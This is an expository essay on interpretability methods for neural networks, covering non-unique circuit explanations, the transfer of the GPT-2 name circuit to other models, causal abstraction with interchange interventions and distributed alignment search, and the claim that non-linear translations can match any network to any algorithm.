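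Méloux and colleagues first looked for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own. They found 85, and the neurons in each could be read as logical steps in about 536 ways on average, which gave 45,543 explanations. The researchers then took two candidate procedures and looked for neurons that matched the steps of either one. A match counted if swapping the neurons' values between inputs changed the answer as the procedure predicted. They found 159 matches, including some for each procedure.

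As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with parts, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with procedures. When the search began with parts, no network had only one explanation. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

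These totals combine uncertainty about procedure with uncertainty about location, because Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same procedure in different neurons. The 159 matches, for example, involve only two procedures. Uncertainty about location is less troubling for anyone who mainly wants to know how the network solves the task, but the procedure is uncertain too, because the network passed the test for both.

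Méloux and colleagues consider several replies. A researcher who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. In their experiments, the obvious rule of choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one, and a single extra neuron is a weak reason to reject a different procedure. Stricter tests could require an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out, and combining several kinds of evidence, as Vilas and colleagues recommend, could rule out more candidates. The most natural objection is that XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has few chances to fail. Méloux and colleagues agree that large language models may be different, but they think others must show why the problem would disappear.

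The name circuit has a milder version of the problem. Wang and colleagues compared their 26 heads with a smaller circuit that left out the backup and negative name movers. Run alone, the smaller circuit matched the full model's lead more closely, to within 0.1 compared with 0.46 for the larger one. The larger circuit did better when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads from both, but the worst-case search found similarly large failures in each. A circuit that reproduces the right answer is therefore not necessarily the one the model uses, and removing heads can reveal differences between candidate circuits that don't show up in their normal output.

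### What carried over between models

The studies allow a comparison of GPT-2 small with two other sets of models.

| Claim about GPT-2 small | GPT-2 Medium | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| The model detects a repeated name, steers the copying heads away from it and copies the other name | Yes | Yes, in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights |
| Duplicate token heads help to detect the repetition | Yes | Not in the 160-million-weight model |
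| Negative heads lower the correct name's score | No, the main one lowers the wrong name's score | No, they lower the wrong name's score |

The three-step outline carried over, but the exact heads could not, because head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, for example, has no counterpart in another model. Even within a single Pythia model, heads did not always keep their roles during training. Circuits also tended to include more components in larger Pythia models, so the circuit's size in GPT-2 small did not carry over either.

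Hu and colleagues take their example of circuits that keep the same procedure while their components change from Tigges and colleagues and from Merullo and colleagues. Tigges and colleagues' results fit that description well, but Merullo and colleagues' main result is closer to the opposite. In GPT-2 Medium, the name and colour tasks used mostly the same heads, but the middle step ruled out a wrong answer in the name task and pointed to the right one in the colour task.

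The outline "detect, avoid, copy" is also much less detailed than the list of 26 heads, so it can remain correct after many changes that would make the list wrong. When researchers described the procedure in more detail, by asking what the negative heads do, it too varied between models. The evidence therefore supports the claim that a coarse procedure transfers between models, but it does not show that procedures in general are more stable than parts.

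The outline is still a useful starting hypothesis for a new model or a new kind of prompt. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites a test in which the name circuit kept working on changed prompts but gained extra connections, and advises researchers not to assume either that a circuit will carry over or that it will fail.

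## Causal abstraction: what "high-level model" means formally

The outline "detect, avoid, copy" is far simpler than a description of the 26 attention heads that carry it out, but both may be true of GPT-2 small. Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when a simple model is true of a more detailed one. Scientists have used it to study weather patterns and brains, and Atticus Geiger and various co-authors have applied it to neural networks. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes the theory as relating causal models "at different granularities". By that description, a high-level model is just a coarser one, but researchers can also use the theory to test whether the coarser model has the right procedure.

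### A network, an algorithm and a map

A causal model consists of variables and a rule for calculating each variable from others. Researchers can intervene on it by fixing a variable at a chosen value, regardless of its rule, and recalculating everything that depends on it. A neural network is a causal model with a variable for every activation, and a proposed algorithm is a causal model that usually has only a few variables.

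Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, link the two with an alignment, which has two parts. One part matches each of the algorithm's variables with a set of activations. The other is a rule, τ, for translating the values of those activations into a value of the variable. If *N* is the network, *A* the algorithm and *i* a change to the network's activations, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network when

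τ(*N* after change *i*) = *A* after change τ(*i*)

for every change *i* that has a counterpart in the algorithm. In other words, changing the network and translating the result has to give the same answer as translating the change and making it in the algorithm.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the example of a small network that takes two pairs of items, each 0 or 1, and computes whether the items match in both pairs or in neither. For the first pair, two neurons compute max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁), so both are 0 if the items match and one of them is 1 if they differ. Another two neurons do the same for the second pair, and a second layer combines the results. The algorithm has three steps: check whether the first pair matches, check whether the second pair matches, and check whether the two answers agree.

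Three operations turn this network into the algorithm. The researcher ignores the second layer, merges the first-layer neurons into two pairs, and merges the values of each pair, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become "no match". Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment is a combination of these operations. Ignoring or merging variables leaves fewer parts in the description, while merging values makes it coarser without changing the number of parts. A coarser description can be a better account of a cause. If a bird pecks at anything red, "the target was red" explains the peck better than "the target was crimson", because the bird would have pecked at scarlet too.

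An alignment therefore involves both relations that people call levels. Each variable in the algorithm corresponds to a group of the network's parts, while the algorithm and the network describe the same whole. An alignment also combines McClamrock's two shifts, since it groups neurons and describes each group by its role in the task.

### Swapping one variable

Researchers can't test every possible change to a network, so they use interchange interventions, which are activation patches whose effects the algorithm predicts. They patch activations from a source input into the network's run on a base input, then make the matching swap in the algorithm's variables. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that 100% accuracy means the algorithm is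 an exact abstraction of the network, while a lower figure measures how closely it approximates one. In practice, the figure covers only the swaps that researchers tried.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose one network computes *a* + *b* and then adds *c*, while another computes *b* + *c* and then adds *a*. Their outputs always agree. Take the base input (1, 2, 3), for which both networks output 6, and the source input (4, 5, 7). In the first network, the intermediate sum on the source input is 4 + 5 = 9, and putting it into the base run gives 9 + 3 = 12. In the second network, the intermediate sum is 5 + 7 = 12, and putting it into the base run gives 1 + 12 = 13.

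Some sources do not distinguish the two networks. With (4, 5, 6), both would give 12, because *a* and *c* would each have risen by 3. If the inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 9, the two outputs match in 6.7% of all possible swaps. A researcher who wrongly guessed that the first network stores *b* + *c*, when it stores *a* + *b*, would therefore get an interchange intervention accuracy of 6.7%, even though the guessed algorithm always gives the right sum.

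The two algorithms have the same number of variables and use the same operation, so neither is coarser than the other. Like the clock and pizza algorithms, they differ only in procedure, and a swap can distinguish them.

Trained networks can also give the right answers without following the algorithm researchers have in mind. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), a version of BERT, an early Google language model, learned to judge logical relations between sentences very accurately, but its interchange intervention accuracy for one proposed intermediate step was very low. When the researchers also trained the model on swaps and assigned the step to layer 6 or later, both accuracies were nearly perfect.

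### Coarsening until only the function is left

A researcher can simplify either adding algorithm further by ignoring its intermediate sum, which leaves a model with a single output variable, *a* + *b* + *c*.

| Model | True of the network that adds *a* + *b* first | True of the network that adds *b* + *c* first |
|---|---|---|
| Add *a* and *b*, then add *c* | Yes | No |
| Add *b* and *c*, then add *a* | No | Yes |
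| Output *a* + *b* + *c* | Yes | Yes |

The last model is an abstraction of both networks but does not describe how either one adds. It has no intermediate variable to swap, so the only test is whether the network gives the right sums. Interchange intervention accuracy is then the same as ordinary accuracy.

The best argument against treating granularity and levels of analysis as strictly independent is that the same operation, ignoring variables, helps to get from the neurons to the procedure and from the procedure to the function. The mathematics does not mark where one of Marr's levels ends and the next begins. Geiger and colleagues accordingly place Marr's algorithmic level between two extremes of detail, the weights and the function from inputs to outputs.

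Most steps towards a coarser description, however, do not change the kind of question. If 50 neurons jointly store *a* + *b*, merging them into one variable does not change the claim about procedure. The question changes only when the last intermediate step is removed. This change cannot be reversed, because we cannot tell which numbers a network adds first from knowing that it outputs *a* + *b* + *c*.

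As with the cash register, coarsening cannot supply the "why" of Marr's computational level, and extending the causal model to the network's surroundings helps only partly. Geiger and colleagues discuss a classifier that predicts a star rating from a restaurant review. Their causal model includes the diner's experience of the food, service, noise and ambiance, which influences the review and so the predicted rating. A researcher can find out how much good food raises the prediction by ignoring everything except the food and the rating. But explaining why the classifier *should* respond to good food also requires knowing that its job is to predict the diner's opinion.

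### Variables in directions

Early searches for alignments assumed that each variable in an algorithm corresponds to its own group of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this assumption can fail. Suppose that a network determines whether two statements, *p* and *q*, are both true, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its two neurons compute

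*h*₁ = 0.94*p* − 0.34*q*

*h*₂ = 0.34*p* + 0.94*q*

and it answers "true" when *h*₁ + *h*₂ is above 1.8. The total is 1.88 when both statements are true and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the network is always right.

Suppose only *q* is true in the base input, and both *p* and *q* are true in the source input. Copying the first neuron's value from the source run raises the total only to 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output is still "false". If that neuron stored *p*, the output should have changed to "true". The network stores *p* and *q* separately, but along directions that involve both neurons. The value along one direction, 0.94*h*₁ + 0.34*h*₂, always equals *p*, apart from rounding. Replacing the base run's value along that direction with the source run's changes the neurons to 0.60 and 1.28, and the output becomes "true".

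Distributed alignment search is a method for finding such directions. It rotates the activation vector onto new axes, replaces the base run's values on some of those axes with the source run's, and rotates the vector back before the network continues. Training adjusts the rotation, while the network's weights stay fixed, to make the network's answers after these swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible.

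Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried the method on a network with three layers of 16 neurons that they had trained to compare two pairs of items. They tested the three-step algorithm, which checks each pair and then compares the two answers. In the first layer, distributed alignment search reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, while a search through groups of neurons reached at most 60%. Guessing would give 50%. For a rival algorithm that stores only the first item and leaves the rest to the last step, the method reached 52%.

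Changing the axes improved the result by making the procedure visible, without using larger or smaller parts. A rotation turns 16 numbers into 16 other numbers and loses no information, and Geiger and colleagues count such one-to-one translations as staying at the same level of granularity. The evidence for the procedure still came from the swaps.

Perfect accuracy doesn't settle which procedure a network uses. In a second experiment, Geiger and colleagues studied a BERT model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "A man is talking to someone in a car", because every taxi is a car. They looked for a variable that records whether the first word implies the second, and found one in a region of layer 9 with 100% accuracy. They then searched inside that region and found that it split into one part for each word, with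 98% accuracy. The region therefore seemed to store the two words rather than the relation between them.

The adding example shows why the first test missed this. After the swap, a network gives 12 whether it stores 4 and 5 side by side or only their sum, 9. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to swap the first number alone. If the network stores the numbers separately, this swap gives 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If it stores only the sum, the swap is impossible. When Geiger, Wu and colleagues made the corresponding check on the network that compares pairs, they got 51%, so that network seems to store whether the first pair matches. In both experiments, settling a question about procedure required dividing the same region more finely.

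### Matching any network to any algorithm

Distributed alignment search uses only rotations, but the general definition of causal abstraction allows any one-to-one translation of a layer's activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with this much freedom, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for its task. They make five assumptions:

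- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for real networks, though they note that the third can fail in theory. They also show that the second almost always holds for transformers with random weights, if the activations have unlimited precision.

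The result depends heavily on the second assumption. If a layer's activations still identify the input exactly, a complicated enough translation can extract any variable from them, whether or not the network uses it. The translation can also convert a swapped variable into whatever activations make the network give the algorithm's answer.

A small change to the adding example shows how a translation can mislead. Suppose a network stores *s* = *a* + *b* and *c*, outputs their sum, and also keeps a copy of *a* that it never uses. A researcher could describe the same state by *a*, *c* and *u* = *s* + *c* − *a*, which equals *b* + *c*. This description loses nothing, because *s* can be recovered as *a* + *u* − *c*. Swapping in *u* from the source input (4, 5, 7) sets it to 12. With *a* = 1 and *c* = 3 from the base input, *s* becomes 1 + 12 − 3 = 10, and the network answers 10 + 3 = 13. A network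 that adds *b* and *c* first would give the same answer after this swap, although this one adds *a* and *b* first.

Distributed alignment search could not use this translation, because it is not a rotation. If the network kept only *s* and *c*, no translation would work, because the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) would leave the network in the same state, with *s* = 3 and *c* = 3, although *b* + *c* is 5 for the first and 4 for the second. A network that discards this information breaks the second assumption.

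### Experiments on untrained networks

To test whether a translation that provably exists can also be found, Sutter and colleagues trained translations of increasing complexity. The simplest used individual neurons, the next used rotations, and the most complex were neural networks that can run in reverse. On the task of comparing two pairs, rotations matched the three-step algorithm much less well in the third layer than in the first, as Geiger, Wu and colleagues had found. The most complex translations matched it nearly perfectly in every layer, so the match no longer indicated which layers held the variables. They also reached more than 80% in a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task.

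Sutter and colleagues then tested the name task. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear, and they tried to match it to Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The two smallest models never learned the task. The complex translations nevertheless matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. Random weights cannot contain a procedure for choosing names, so the translation must have supplied it in these cases.

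Sutter and colleagues point out that the proof does not guarantee that a translation will work on new inputs. This limitation applies less to the experiments, which measured accuracy on examples not used to train the translations. But those examples had the same form as the training ones, so a harder test with different kinds of sentence might still reveal a translation that performs the computation itself.

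Another reply is to allow only simple translations. In the 410-million-weight model, a complex translation matched the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training, but rotations came close only once the model had learned the task. The accuracy figure is therefore more informative when we also know how simple the translation is. But it is hard to decide how simple a translation must be. Researchers had the same argument about probes, since a powerful probe can learn a task by itself, and Sutter and colleagues say it remains unsettled.

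Restricting translations to rotations also assumes that networks store information linearly. Geiger and colleagues reported in 2025 that they knew of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that required a nonlinear translation. Variables in small networks trained to repeat sequences do require one. These networks store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's length, so a search limited to rotations could miss the variables.

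Rotations do not entirely remove the problem either. When Geiger and colleagues applied distributed alignment search to networks with random weights, it gained no accuracy in small networks, but accuracy rose as they made the hidden layer much larger than the 16-number input. A high score is therefore more convincing when the same search scores poorly on an untrained copy of the network.

Philosophers met a similar problem decades earlier, when Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is acceptable, almost anything implements almost any computation. David Chalmers responded by requiring that the physical system's parts have the same causal relations as the computation's. The results of Sutter and colleagues suggest that a causal requirement is not enough if researchers may choose the parts freely. Geiger and colleagues accept that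 a claim about implementation is always relative to a set of permitted translations. They argue that researchers should choose the set according to what they want from an explanation, especially how well it predicts behaviour in new situations. This seems right, but it means the definition alone cannot determine which algorithm a network runs.

### When two interpretations are equivalent

Sun and Toneva compare sets of networks because many networks can implement the same algorithm and a single network can match several algorithms. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. If researchers restrict the translations enough, the two adding algorithms are not equivalent, because the network that adds *a* and *b* first implements only one of them.

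To allow for partial agreement, Sun and Toneva define a distance between interpretations. They fix the network's architecture and measure the distance between two sets of weights by comparing the activations each set produces on the task. The distance between two interpretations is the greatest distance from any network that implements one of them to the nearest network that implements the other.

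They also define interpretive compression, which is the greatest distance between any two networks that implement the same interpretation. It is zero when the interpretation is a complete copy of the network under a single alignment, and largest when the interpretation is a single output variable under any translation. The interpretation "add *a* and *b*, then add *c*" falls in between.

Compression thus measures how much an explanation leaves open. On this scale, an algorithm and a function differ only in degree, which supports the case against strict independence. But the amount of compression also depends on which translations are permitted, so looser translation rules can increase an algorithm's compression even if the algorithm stays the same.

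Sun and Toneva use compression to work out when similar activations are evidence of a shared interpretation. If κ₁ and κ₂ are the compressions of two interpretations, and *r* is the difference between the two networks' activations after the best linear translation between them, then

distance between interpretations ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + *r* + error terms.

Similar activations imply similar interpretations when both compressions are small. When they are large, the limit is too loose to guarantee this, and two networks with similar activations could have quite different interpretations.

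They applied their method to the name task in GPT-2 and Pythia models. For each model, they made variants by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. They then checked whether the model's activations were closer to those of its own variants than to another model's. A score of 1 means the two models are indistinguishable by this comparison, and 0 means they are always distinguishable. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

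These scores fit the earlier finding that the two families share the outline of the name circuit but differ in its details. They are weaker evidence that all the Pythia models use one procedure. Models in the same family share a design and training data, which could make their activations similar for reasons unrelated to how they choose a name.
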